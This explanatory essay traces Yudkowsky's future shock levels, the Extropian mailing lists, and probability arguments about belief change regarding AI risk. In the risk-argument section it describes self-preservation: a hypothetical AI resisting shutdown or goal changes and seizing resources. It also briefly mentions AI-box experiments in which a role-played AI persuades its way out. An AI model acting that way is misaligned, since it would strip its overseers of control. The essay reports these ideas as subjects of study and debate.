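# Future shock levels and how researchers and the public come to accept or reject radical claims about AI

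## What are future shock levels, and where did they come from?

Future shock levels are a scale from 0 to 4 that ranks people by the most radical technologies they can think about calmly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, published the scale on his website in 1999. People at level 0 are comfortable with everyday technology and little beyond it, while people at level 4 can discuss machines far more intelligent than any human, and what those machines might do with the Solar System, without alarm.

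Yudkowsky meant the scale to help enthusiasts decide how much of their picture of the future to share with newcomers. It has lasted beyond that use because it suggests an explanation of disagreement. People who reject a claim about the future may be reacting to its strangeness without weighing the reasons for it. People who have heard strange claims for years may also have grown used to them without ever checking them.

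### Toffler's future shock

The phrase "future shock" comes from the American writer Alvin Toffler, who used it in a 1965 magazine article and made it famous with his 1970 book *Future Shock*. It means the distress people feel when too much changes in too short a time. Toffler modelled it on culture shock, the disorientation of a traveller in a foreign society where familiar cues don't work. He thought people could suffer the same thing at home if their own society changed fast enough, but they could not return to the society they knew. Wilson (2019), in *Back to the 'Future Shock'*, an article for the British Psychological Society, compares future shock to the overstimulation of people who survive wars and earthquakes, and lists its symptoms as confusion, anxiety, irritability and withdrawal into apathy.

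Toffler was mostly concerned with ordinary changes, such as careers that no longer last a lifetime, homes that people leave behind, goods that they throw away, and friendships that end when someone moves. He used "future shock" to describe the effect of living through these changes. Yudkowsky applied the term to people hearing about changes that have not happened and may never happen. A printer who lost his trade in 1970 could have suffered future shock in Toffler's sense without having heard of any futuristic technology. Reading a web page could be enough to cause it in Yudkowsky's sense, even for a professor whose own life is stable. Evidence for Toffler's claims about stress therefore does not automatically support Yudkowsky's scale.

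### The Extropians

Yudkowsky's first readers were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death. Many belonged to a libertarian branch of the movement whose members called themselves Extropians. In *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000) described a group centred in California that wanted to advance every kind of technology as fast as possible and get rid of governments. A later Effective Altruism Forum post, *a double feature on the extropians*, lists as prominent members the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea of nanotechnology. Several of them appear again in the later history of arguments about AI.

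The Extropians met on an email list that was originally private and open only to paying members. Yudkowsky (1999) learned from another subscriber that nobody had archived its early years. The Singularity was a recurring subject on the list. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) had predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge joined the list's debate on the idea in September 1998. A selection of the posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) opens with the question of whether human beings could understand their successors.

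Yudkowsky (1999) announced a new mailing list that April in the message *LIST*. He described the Extropians at their best as "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock", but also reported complaints that they never got round to anything practical. His new list was for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible, and its rules barred discussion of whether a given future was desirable in principle.

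In November 1996, Yudkowsky was already worried about how to talk to everyone else. He asked for help with a form letter that would put "our memes" in a short, attractive outline (Yudkowsky 1996). A meme, in the biologist Richard Dawkins's sense, is an idea that spreads by being copied from one mind to another.

### The five levels

The scale sorted both the ideas and the audiences.

| Level | Example technologies | People Yudkowsky expected to be comfortable there |
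|---|---|---|
| SL0 | Technology in everyday use | The average person, including most journalists and politicians |
| SL1 | Virtual reality, living to be a hundred, the frontier of current technology | Technophiles, programmers, scientists, early adopters |
| SL2 | An end to death from ageing, travel to other planets, major genetic engineering | Science-fiction fans |
| SL3 | Nanotechnology, human-equivalent AI, uploading | Transhumanists and Extropians |
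| SL4 | The Singularity, superhuman intelligence, Jupiter Brains | Singularitarians |

Nanotechnology here means machines that build things molecule by molecule, which goes well beyond what the word means in industry today. Uploading means copying a person's brain into a computer in enough detail that the copy thinks and remembers as the person did. A Jupiter Brain is a computer the size of a giant planet. The Singularity has had several definitions, but at the time Yudkowsky used it to mean the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence. In Vinge's view, people could no longer predict what would happen after that point.

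AI appears at two levels, with human-equivalent AI at SL3, beside nanotechnology, and superhuman intelligence at SL4. People can imagine a machine as clever as a person fitting into a recognisable world, as a colleague or a competitor. But a machine cleverer than its makers might design a still cleverer one, and the world in which that happens is much harder to picture. *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, a later blog post, notes that the lower levels combine many separate technologies, whereas SL4 concerns what would follow from just one.

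Rising (2008) taught the levels alongside Toffler's book in *Society in Motion*, lecture notes for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rising described the top two levels by saying that the transhumanist at SL3 wants to become the futuristic technology, while for the Singularity advocate at SL4, the whole world becomes it.

A person's level was meant to measure what they could consider without being shocked, regardless of what they had heard of or believed. By October 2000, however, Yudkowsky (2000) was already remarking that nearly everyone used it for something else.

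### What the scale was for

The fullest account of how the scale was used comes from a recruiting plan, Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (1999). It proposed to build a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gained each time. Yudkowsky wanted it finished by 2010 and preferably by 2005, because he considered nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out the human race and believed AI had to come first. He needed donors, writers and very good programmers to help, and politicians and the general public to leave the project alone.

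He used the levels to decide whom to approach, and in what order. He assumed that an article needed at least a thousand actual readers to produce one helpful recruit, and guessed that an audience already at SL2 or SL3 would do about ten times better. The first articles should therefore go to places such as Slashdot, a news site popular with programmers, and the science-fiction magazine *Analog*. Silicon Valley at large would come next. He would turn to the general public only when he had to, or when the movement could withstand a public row.

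He also used the levels to decide what an article should include. An article for readers at SL1 or SL2 should mention nanotechnology and AI but leave out "Powers", his word for minds far beyond human ones, and should not explain how each mind might build a smarter one. Readers who wanted more could follow a link to a website that left less out.

Yudkowsky saw that this could become deceptive, so he proposed a test called "Invariance under the whole story". A writer could omit things as long as a reader who later learned everything would not feel that the first article had been a lie. Under this test, a writer could stay vague about what superhuman minds would do and let readers imagine it at their own level, but could not describe a few modestly enhanced humans making scientific discoveries while really expecting AI to rebuild the Solar System molecule by molecule. The test rules out some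 dishonest writing, but it relies on writers to judge how readers would feel, and a writer eager for recruits may misjudge this.

His rule was to minimise jumps of more than two levels, so he reserved concrete descriptions of SL4 for readers at SL2 and above. He thought it impossible to say much about the Singularity without reaching SL3, which would require an SL0 audience to jump three levels, and he conceded that this might be unavoidable in the long run. He allowed writers to ignore the rule when circumstances called for it. *The Plan* gives this looser version, but a stricter one also circulates, in which one can rarely introduce people to ideas more than one level above their own.

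Both versions began as Yudkowsky's generalisations from how people had responded to his own web pages, not as research findings, and he acknowledged that his figures were rough. He ran no experiments to test whether small steps persuade newcomers better than large ones.

He also wrote that future shock strengthens any reaction, good or bad, and that an article needs some of it to interest people at all. If so, shock might help explain why some people embrace a radical claim, as well as why others will not listen to it.

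The Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology and listed Yudkowsky as a Senior Associate, recommended the scale to its readers in an undated notice. It invited them to find the level they could face with "calm acceptance" and to check that lower levels seemed boring and higher ones flaky. By that check, any level will feel right to the person at that level. The institute called the scale, or something very like it, a key tool of "memetic engineering", the deliberate design of ideas so that they spread.

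The organisation did not endorse any level as correct, but it suggested careful wording as one way to move people up the scale, for instance by making Level 4 ideas friendlier to newcomers. These positions are slightly at odds, since an organisation with no view on which level is correct has no obvious reason to want people higher. Declining to endorse a level was still sound, because the scale ranks reactions to claims, and a person's calm on hearing that machines will soon outthink humanity is not evidence that the claim is true.

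### The SL4 mailing list

Yudkowsky later started a mailing list named after the top level. According to *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a memoir by an early participant, it split off from the Extropians list after Yudkowsky argued there that most people cannot think coherently about technology too many levels above what they already know. This claim is stronger than the one in *The Plan* because it concerns people's ability to reason, not just their comfort. The account relies on one person's memory more than twenty years later.

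The new list had moderators. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, and said that advanced topics were generally preferred to going over the basics again. This presumably suited people who already accepted the basics and frustrated anyone who doubted them. Members reported on experiments in which one person played an AI locked in a computer and tried, by typed conversation alone, to talk another person into letting it out. Some members later moved to the blog Overcoming Bias and the forum LessWrong, where the discussion of AI risk continued.

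According to *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, the biggest topic on SL4 was whether AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's) would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky now argued that it would be dangerous, a large change from his recent plan to build one as fast as possible as a defence against nanotechnology. The memoirist eventually came to agree with him, but says some of the others never did.

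### The risk argument

The case that Yudkowsky and others went on to make has many versions. Most of them share four steps.

1. People may build advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and its abilities may go on growing well past the human level.
2. The builders may fail to give it the goals they intend. They might specify the wrong goal, or a system might learn something that resembles the right goal in training and departs from it elsewhere.
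3. Agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals. This claim is called instrumental convergence. A system that only wants to prove theorems can prove more of them if it stays in operation and acquires more computers, and so can a system that only wants to make money earn more that way. Either would then have a reason to resist people who tried to switch it off or change its goals.
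4. If such a system were much more capable than the people opposing it, they might be unable to stop it. The outcome could be human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future, which is what existential risk from AI means.

The conclusion is that a catastrophe is possible. How likely it is depends on how much confidence each step deserves, and critics can dispute any of them. They may doubt that AI will get that far, or expect engineers to solve the problem of goals as they have solved other problems. They may also deny that real systems will pursue goals single-mindedly enough for the third step to apply, or trust people to keep enough control to limit the harm a misdirected system could do.

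People who knew the subject well disagreed about it from early on. In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at length on their blog whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. Yudkowsky thought it could. Hanson, who had been discussing the Singularity with him for a decade, expected slower gains spread across many systems and firms. Their disagreement bears mainly on the fourth step, because slow progress would give people time to notice and correct a system with the wrong goals.

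## Does the scale measure comfort, knowledge or belief?

Hanson and Yudkowsky could both discuss superhuman AI at length without alarm, so the scale puts them on the same level, yet they expected it to have very different consequences. A person's shock level is therefore a poor guide to what they believe. People have used the levels to describe at least four things: whether someone can hear an idea calmly, whether they know about it, whether it fascinates them, and whether they think it will happen. The four often go together, because people read about what fascinates them and get used to what they read about. When they don't, a single number from 0 to 4 can't describe them all.

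### Taking an idea in stride

Yudkowsky wrote in a mailing-list message of 14 October 2000 that a person's shock level was supposed to measure what they could "take in stride", not what they knew about. He was replying to another subscriber, Alex Future Bokov, who had suggested that Extropians and New Agers both score high on the scale, and that New Agers merely lack the critical thinking to keep their fanciful ideas in check. Yudkowsky said that someone at SL2 should be able to think about exploring the galaxy "without turning a hair". By that standard, he put New Agers at about SL −3, because pyramids could still impress them.

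The joke blurs the distinction it is meant to defend, because it treats being impressed as being shocked. An astronomer may still find Saturn beautiful after forty years of looking at it and think clearly about its rings. A New Ager may likewise be thrilled by pyramids and calmly accept the radical, false claim that they focus healing energy. The reply therefore doesn't refute Bokov's point that people can become comfortable with strange ideas whether or not they check them.

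In the same message Yudkowsky conceded that "just about everyone" was using the levels for what fascinates people. He wrote that he generally let an audience decide what such a term meant, and that he should probably revise his document to match. Later descriptions moved toward that usage. In the 2008 lecture notes, Rising described the science-fiction fan at SL2 as "obsessed" with futuristic technology. The Foresight Institute's check also mixed interest with belief, since being bored by the lower levels is a lack of interest and calling the higher ones flaky is a judgement about whether they are true. Someone who finds uploading upsetting because she thinks it likely would have no way to place herself on the scale.

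A former Singularitarian commenting on the blog post *Shock Levels are Point Estimates* wrote that they were comfortable discussing any scenario, however wild, without believing it would happen. This person is at SL4 by Yudkowsky's definition, but might be near the bottom of a scale that measured belief.

Some evidence suggests that this combination is common. In 2009 the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank with a transhumanist readership, polled its readers on predictions such as the revival of people now in cryonic storage, or an end to economic scarcity within fifty years. IEET's *Promoting Principles, Not Predictions* reported that not all of them were convinced. However, the pollsters deliberately worded many of the statements as certainties, so some readers may have been rejecting the certainty rather than the technology.

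People can also believe a radical claim without being calm about it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who began working on existential risk from AI in the late 2010s, recalls in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) meeting people whom the subject had left frightened or depressed. They had studied superhuman AI and took it seriously, but their distress would give them a low shock level on Yudkowsky's definition.

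Carlsmith also met many people who were convinced intellectually but not emotionally, and he was one of them. He found the argument strong enough to take seriously, but it felt abstract. Looking at farmland from a bus, he wondered whether he was supposed to imagine it all covered in computers. He was calm because the danger did not seem real to him. He would get the same score as the former Singularitarian, who was calm because of disbelief, and a veteran of the mailing lists, who might be calm from long habit.

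### De Blanc's puzzle

Peter de Blanc treated the levels as a scale of belief in *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, which he reposted from his blog to LessWrong in February 2010. He took a higher level to mean belief in more powerful and radical technologies. He added that higher levels count as more correct, and that careful thinking and exposure to ideas tend to raise a person's level. If all this is true, he argued, shock levels are "an example of human insanity".

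His argument depends on conservation of expected evidence, the rule that a rational person's probability now equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after seeing new evidence. Suppose that Maria gives molecular manufacturing, or nanotechnology in Yudkowsky's sense, a 20% chance of arriving within a century. A laboratory is about to test a prototype. She thinks the test has a 25% chance of succeeding, which would raise her probability to 50%, and a 75% chance of failing, which would lower it to 10%. Her average future probability is

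0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%,

which is where she started. Had the average come to 30%, she would have been expecting the test to persuade her on balance, and she should have moved to 30% without waiting for it.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, derived the rule from ordinary probability theory. Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up. Then

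P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E),

where P(H|E) is the probability of H once E has turned up. If E would raise the probability of H, its absence must lower it. Yudkowsky's illustration came from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. Spee described in 1631 how accusers treated a wicked life as proof of guilt, and a virtuous life as proof too, because witches pretend to be virtuous. Under the rule, they could have one of these proofs but not both.

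A newcomer to futurism who learns that study raises people's shock levels seems to be in the position Maria would be in if her average had come to 30%. They can foresee that reading more will lead them to believe in more technology, so it seems they should believe in it now.

De Blanc answered that people picture a single future when they should spread their probability over many. He imagined two futurists considering four technologies that might arrive in the next hundred years: molecular manufacturing, faster-than-light travel, psychic powers and perpetual motion. The novice gives each a 20% chance. The expert gives molecular manufacturing 70%, faster-than-light travel 8%, and the other two 1% each. Each person's probabilities add up to 0.8, so both expect the same number of technologies on average.

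If they must describe only the future they think most likely, the novice rounds every 20% down to zero and describes a world with none of the four technologies. The expert rounds 70% up and describes a world with molecular manufacturing. The novice then appears to be at SL0 and the expert at SL3, although they expect the same amount of new technology.

One of de Blanc's readers worked out the whole distribution, assuming that the arrival of one of the four technologies would not make another more or less likely.

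| Number of the four technologies that arrive | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 27% |
| One | 41% | 66% |
| Two | 15% | 7% |
| Three or more | 3% | 0.1% |

The expert is more confident that at least one of these technologies will arrive. But the novice gives an 18% chance to a world with at least two of them, more than twice the expert's 7%, so the person who looks like SL0 considers a very strange future more likely. The independence assumption is doubtful, because a discovery that overturned enough physics to allow faster-than-light travel might also allow perpetual motion. Dropping the assumption would change the figures in the table but not the average of 0.8.

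The example also shows why the novice's picture could grow with study even if the novice reasoned perfectly. If the novice eventually learns the truth about all four technologies, each has a 20% chance of being added to the picture, so a picture that began with none will end with 0.8 of them on average. The novice can predict this growth without breaking the rule, because the rule applies to probabilities, not to a picture made by rounding them off. Rounding can also make a picture likely to shrink with study. Someone who starts out giving each of four technologies a 70% chance will picture all four, but should expect to end up with only 2.8.

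So de Blanc's charge of insanity applies to people who mistake the rounded picture for everything they believe. His example can't show whether real people do this, because he invented the numbers to make the logic clear. One commenter doubted that most people had considered the possibilities they were supposedly rounding down, and someone who has never heard of molecular manufacturing hasn't given it a 20% probability to round. Asking people for probabilities instead of descriptions would help to settle the question. If de Blanc is right, much of the difference between low and high shock levels should then disappear.

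His exemption for SL4 matters for arguments about AI because SL4 rests on a single technology. When there are four technologies, the novice's extra belief in psychic powers and perpetual motion can balance the expert's extra belief in molecular manufacturing, but this can't happen when there is only one. If one person gives superhuman AI a 20% chance and another gives it 70%, they really disagree, and a steady movement from 20% towards 70% among people who study the subject needs some other explanation.

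### Who can foresee a change of mind?

The simplest reply to de Blanc was that he had changed the subject from comfort to belief. One commenter observed that someone who stands in front of a cliff every day for a month can confidently predict being less afraid of heights by the end. No rule of probability forbids that prediction, because fear is not an estimate. The puzzle therefore does not arise under Yudkowsky's original definition, which concerns comfort.

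The objection returns if people's beliefs rise along with their comfort. Another commenter replied that if Alice knows more than Bob, she may be able to predict how his beliefs will change as he learns what she knows, and Bob is not irrational for being unable to predict this himself. *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, gives the arithmetic for two rival models that each start with a 50% chance of being true. On average, the data will raise a model's probability to 60% if it is true and lower it to 40% if it is false. Bob doesn't know which model is true, so he expects an average of 50%. Alice does know, so she can expect him to move ten points towards the truth.

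This reasoning justifies climbing the scale only if the people higher up are better informed. It also assumes that Bob sees a fair sample of the evidence. If Alice chooses everything he reads, she may be able to predict that he will come to agree with her even when she is wrong, unless he allows for how she chose it. Newcomers who learned about the future from an enthusiasts' mailing list ran some risk of this, as do those who learn about it only from the enthusiasts' critics.

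De Blanc wrote "considered more correct" without specifying by whom. A commenter pointed out that Alice at SL4 will think Bob more correct with every step he takes up from SL0, while Bob will think the same of every step she takes down. People move in both directions, so we can't tell from the steps alone which of the two is right. De Blanc had told readers that he had left a "mind projection fallacy", a confusion between how things are and how they look to somebody, in the post for them to find. He didn't say where it was, but this phrase is a plausible candidate.

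The same mistake is more obvious in *The Enlightenment Test*, a web quiz that gave each person a "memetic shock level" from 0 to 4 and described those at level 3 as "borderline Enlightened". The quiz's numbering may not come from Yudkowsky. When members of the discussion site Physics Forums argued over the quiz, one complained that it mixed its author's opinions with scientific facts and rewarded people for agreeing with both. In *Eutopia is Scary*, a 2009 essay on why even a good future might frighten people of the present, Yudkowsky called "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying non-sequiturs.

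### Worry about AI that rises on schedule

In 2023, Carlsmith examined foreseeable changes of mind after noticing that each impressive new AI system seemed to make people more worried about existential risk. He asked why, if they had expected AI to improve, they waited for the improvement before worrying.

As part of his answer, Carlsmith shows that the direction of a change can be quite predictable, as it was for Maria, who expected her probability to fall three times out of four. The rule requires only that the average of the possible future estimates equal the current one. This corrects a common misreading, suggested by de Blanc's statement that a rational person's estimate should look like a random walk, that the estimate is as likely to rise as to fall. Carlsmith imagines someone who is 80% sure that a coming model will be "scary smart". This person would put the chance of an existential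 catastrophe from AI at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which makes 42% overall. The person can be 80% sure of becoming more worried without breaking the rule, because the likely rise, from 42% to 50%, is small and the unlikely fall, to 10%, is large.

A sceptic can also expect to become more worried while remaining a sceptic. Carlsmith credits the AI researcher Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river. The people aboard are 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead, and they know that if there is no waterfall, they will see a sign saying so after the first mile. If there is a waterfall, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them. Their chance of dying is therefore 8%, but they are 80% sure that they will see no sign, which would raise it to 10%. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably harmless should also expect to become somewhat more worried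 as it approaches.

The rule does limit how strongly people can expect their probability to rise. Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability will double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. A person at 1% who saw a 60% chance of later being at 2% would expect to be at 1.2% on average, even if their probability fell to zero in every other case. Carlsmith considers a sceptic who gives the risk less than one chance in a thousand but would go above 1% if the argument appeared in a leading journal. If they think publication even 10% likely, that possibility alone contributes one in a thousand, so their present figure is too low. The limit also applies to believers. Anyone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should think it no more than 1% likely that they will ever drop to 99%.

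Carlsmith applied the test to himself. In a 2021 report, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%. He also gave a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI would arrive by then, so his figures implied a risk of only about 8% if it did. When he imagined facing such machines, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant. Soon after the report came out, he more than doubled his estimate, a change he should have thought less than 50% likely. He acknowledges that he may have picked up new evidence in the meantime, but suspects that the 5% was simply a mistake.

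He attributes this to a gap between what he thought and what he felt. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but he was still startled when he first used the new ones, and that feeling influenced him in a way his forecast had not. Comfort and belief are different, but in his case discomfort changed what he believed.

An estimate made in fear is not obviously better than one made calmly. A person with a phobia of flying may know that they will think a crash more likely once aboard, but they should not adopt that opinion on the ground. Carlsmith mentions this case, calls it a matter of judgement, and says that he tends to trust his future self, who will have seen more. If he is less frightened when the machines arrive, he would count that as evidence too. A critic could accept all of his mathematics and reply that an impressive demonstration is the kind of experience that makes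 people overestimate a danger.

Even a large shift of opinion in one direction may reveal little about anyone's rationality. Suppose a thousand people read the same argument about AI and nine hundred become more worried. They may have been too complacent before, or the argument may have been better than they had reason to expect, or it may have been misleading. Because they all saw the same evidence, their shifts are closer to one observation than to a thousand independent ones. To catch people breaking the rule, a researcher would have to track their probabilities on many separate questions and check whether these keep moving in the same direction.

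### Do the levels form one ladder?

Even a scale that measured only comfort would have a further problem, because the numbering implies that anyone who is calm at SL3 is also calm at SL1 and SL2. Social scientists call a scale with this property a Guttman scale, after the American sociologist Louis Guttman, who described it in the 1940s. School mathematics comes close to one, since nearly everyone who can solve a quadratic equation can also do long division.

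Suppose a survey asks people whether they are calm about one technology from each of SL1, SL2, SL3 and SL4. Of the 16 possible patterns of yes and no, only five fit a ladder: no to everything, yes to the lowest item alone, yes to the lowest two, yes to the lowest three, and yes to all four. A software engineer who is comfortable with human-equivalent AI but disturbed by genetically engineered children does not fit, because she accepts a higher level and rejects a lower one. People may also react differently to technologies at the same level. SL2 includes both travel to other planets and an end to death from ageing, and plenty of people might be calm about the first but disturbed by the second.

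Guttman's method is to count the answers that break the ladder. If 100 people answer four questions each and 30 of the 400 answers are out of place, the ladder reproduces 92.5% of them, and researchers have conventionally required at least 90%. That figure can mislead when most people give the same answer to each question. If 97% of people are calm about the SL1 item, 80% about SL2, 10% about SL3 and 2% about SL4, somebody who ignored the ladder and guessed the more common answer to each question would be right for 97%, 80%, 90% and 98% of people, or about 91% on average. A convincing study would need to test several technologies from each level and show that the ladder clearly outperforms this guessing.

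A study of the scale would have to measure comfort, knowledge, fascination and belief separately. Researchers could ask people how uneasy an idea makes them and record their heart rate as they hear it, test their knowledge with factual questions, ask how much more they would like to read, and ask how probable they think the idea is. If the four scores rose and fell together, a single level might serve for all of them. Researchers would need to repeat the measurements, because an answer can reflect the mood of the day. Carlsmith reports that on some days he can't see how things could go well with AI, and on others the argument for catastrophe seems oddly specific to him. They would also have to keep track of people who lose interest, because the impression that levels mostly go up comes from communities of enthusiasts, where anyone whose level goes down may stop posting.

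Nobody appears to have published data of this kind. IEET's poll covered only belief. A survey now would also need new examples, because some technologies on the scale have become more familiar since 1999. Talking to a computer in plain English is now an everyday activity, and a person can get used to it while remaining as uneasy as ever about living to 300.

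## Does calling critics shocked answer their criticism?

Nobody has measured shock levels, but people can still use them in an argument. Suppose a biologist named Anna says that advanced AI won't threaten humanity, because real systems will never pursue a goal single-mindedly enough. Someone who disagrees could dispose of her objection like this:

1. Anna rejects the claim that advanced AI could pose an existential risk.
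2. Anna is at a low shock level.
3. People at low shock levels reject claims like this one whether or not they are true.
4. Therefore nobody needs to answer Anna's objection.

If Anna's opponent infers that her future shock level is low only from her rejection of the claim, the argument is circular, because everyone who disagreed would count as shocked. Her opponent needs separate evidence, such as how she reacts when the conversation turns to uploading or to people living for 300 years. She may discuss both calmly and still think the risk argument is wrong.

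The argument also works only if shock fairly reliably leads people to reject a claim, but Carlsmith had met people who were frightened by a claim and still believed it. At least one such person posted on the Extropians' list, writing in an October 2000 thread about Yudkowsky that the approach of a Singularity "scares the hell out of me". This person would probably have lobbied to prevent or delay it, but saw no workable way to do so and planned to become an early adopter instead. Nobody knows how common such people are.

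Even if Anna is shocked, and even if shocked people usually reject such claims, it doesn't follow that her objection is wrong. She gave a reason for it. Whether real systems will pursue goals single-mindedly depends on the systems, even if she thought of her objection in a panic. Judging a claim by where the belief came from instead of by the reasons for it is called the genetic fallacy.

In the 1940s, the British writer C. S. Lewis named a version of this fallacy "Bulverism", after an imaginary man called Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that he only said so because he was a man. Bulver concluded that he didn't need to refute anybody. He could assume that his opponents were wrong and explain how they came to be so silly. Lewis's rule was to show that someone is wrong before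 explaining why they made the mistake. If a man claims to have a large bank balance and you suspect wishful thinking, you should first check his figures, and use his wishes to explain the error only if you find one.

Lewis's rule applies equally to believers and sceptics. When someone attributes an opponent's view to a state of mind, we can ask whether they answered the opponent's argument first.

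### What a person's opinion is worth

The origin of an opinion does matter when a person offers nothing else. If Ben says a technology will never work and gives no reason, we can assess his claim only by how good his judgment is.

Suppose Ben would reject the claim 95% of the time if it were false and 90% of the time if it were true. His rejection is then only 95/90, or about 1.06, times as likely if the claim is false. This figure is the likelihood ratio, and a ratio of 1 would mean that his opinion told us nothing. Someone who gave the claim a 50% chance before hearing from Ben should afterwards give it

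(0.90 × 50%) / (0.90 × 50% + 0.95 × 50%) ≈ 48.6%.

Clara, an enthusiast, would accept the claim 95% of the time if it were true and 90% of the time if it were false. Her acceptance is therefore as weak a piece of evidence as Ben's rejection.

| What we hear | Ben, who nearly always rejects | Clara, who nearly always accepts |
|---|---|---|
| "It will happen" | 50% rises to 67% | 50% rises to 51% |
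| "It won't happen" | 50% falls to 49% | 50% falls to 33% |

Both of them give us useful evidence when they judge a claim differently than they usually do. Ben would accept 10% of true claims but only 5% of false ones, so if he accepts a claim, we should take that claim more seriously.

Having more people can make up for some of this weakness. Ten people like Ben who decided independently would together lower an estimate of 50% to about 37%. But if all ten are put off by the same strangeness, their opinions may be little better as evidence than one person's. The same is true of ten people like Clara from one mailing list.

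This arithmetic doesn't apply to an argument that we can check for ourselves. Suppose a forecaster predicts that computers will be a thousand times faster in ten years, and Ben points out that the forecaster's own data show speed doubling every two years, not every year, which makes the increase 32-fold. Ben's feelings don't affect that calculation. His bias is still a reason to be careful, because he probably looked harder for mistakes than for supporting evidence and may have left out the supporting evidence. His bias matters most when we can't follow his reasoning and have to take his word for it.

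The figures of 95% and 90% are invented. Estimating them for a real critic would require the critic's record on technologies that are now known to have succeeded or failed. A critic who had dismissed 19 of 20 failures and 18 of 20 successes would match Ben. Without such a record, anyone who says that a critic would have rejected the claim anyway is also relying on invented figures.

### Cases from the mailing lists

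There are few documented examples of people dismissing critics as shocked. The clearest comes from March 2001, when the science-fiction writer Charlie Stross told the Extropians that "we need critics". Yudkowsky replied that another participant, Samantha Atkins, was a useful critic and that "these people" were not. He wrote that asking tough and creative questions took intelligence and "future-shock-adaption", and that the others were "just panicking over the basics".

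He didn't answer any of the critics' points, so the message fails Lewis's test. He also didn't name the critics, so it's hard to know whether he had answered them elsewhere. His praise for Atkins shows that he didn't attribute all criticism to shock. But he treated being used to the future as a qualification for criticising it well, although familiarity can also dull criticism.

Yudkowsky had objected to a similar shortcut a year earlier. In a January 2000 message, he complained that one subscriber seemed to consider himself right, and another man wrong, because of their ages. He called this "unacceptable as a rational argument" (Yudkowsky, 2000). The same objection applies to dismissing critics because of their low shock level.

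In another case, the label came with a reason. In October 2004, during an SL4 list discussion of whether giving up the idea of free will would threaten moral and legal foundations, one writer called the legal consequences of AI "an SL3- topic", apparently meaning SL3 or below. The writer was labeling the topic rather than a critic, and had first explained that after a Singularity legal systems would either not exist or be changed beyond recognition. This was an answer, though it would satisfy only a reader who already expected a Singularity.

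These messages are too few and too short to show a habit. Participants in later forums also kept using the levels to decide how much to tell newcomers.

In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky warned against the inference "I shock you therefore I'm right". He pointed out that most possible changes are for the worse, so very little of the discomfort that people feel about change comes from things getting better. He also thought Benjamin Franklin would be amazed, disgusted and frightened by the present, even if Franklin agreed that life had improved. Without the warning, this example might have encouraged readers to conclude that people who recoil from a proposal are merely behind the times.

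He also described an experiment on himself, in which he designed a world for a story that was supposed to be better than ours but offend him as much as possible. It had no textbooks, and people considered it bad manners to discuss science in public, as we do giving away the end of a film. After a while he began to wonder whether abolishing textbooks might be a good idea. He mentioned no new evidence about how people learn; he had just spent a long time imagining the place. Someone could reach the highest shock level in the same way, with more radical beliefs but no better reasons for them.

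### "AGI-pilled"

The AI industry has newer terms that grade people by what they have supposedly grasped. Someone who is "AGI-pilled" is convinced that AGI is coming soon and will change nearly everything. The suffix comes from *The Matrix*, whose hero swallows a red pill and discovers that the world he knew was a simulation. Ilya Sutskever popularised the slogan "Feel the AGI" among his colleagues when he was OpenAI's chief scientist. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a book-length essay called *Situational Awareness*, pilots' term for knowing what is going on around the aircraft. He estimated that perhaps a few hundred people had this awareness of AI, most of them in San Francisco and at the AI companies.

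The terms "AGI-pilled" and "situational awareness" imply that agreement is a form of understanding. Nobody who doubts that AGI is near can be AGI-pilled, though a calm disbeliever can be at SL4. A reader who studied Aschenbrenner's essay closely and decided that his extrapolation was faulty would lack situational awareness in his sense, however much she knew about the subject.

Aschenbrenner passes Lewis's test, however, because he argued for his forecast. He estimated how fast computing power and algorithmic efficiency had grown between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4, extended the trends, and concluded that AGI by 2027 was plausible. He added that others had called the few hundred people he described crazy, but they had trusted the trends and predicted recent progress correctly. He allowed that they might be wrong about the next few years. A record of correct predictions is the right sort of evidence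 for trusting someone's judgement, although a fair count would have to include enthusiasts whose confident predictions failed. The slogans alone fail the test, because telling someone to feel the AGI gives them nothing to check.

### Yampolskiy's classification of sceptics

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at the University of Louisville, has diagnosed the critics much more systematically. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), he first listed the kinds of critics: non-experts, AI researchers whose expertise lies outside safety, professional sceptics, people who don't know the literature, people who have met only weak versions of the arguments, and people with a conflict of interest. He compared those with a conflict of interest to tobacco companies that assured the public cigarettes were safe. He also quoted a suggestion by the risk researcher Seth Baum, similar to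 the shock diagnosis, that some people may reject the prospect of machines outperforming them because it threatens their self-worth, even if it is true.

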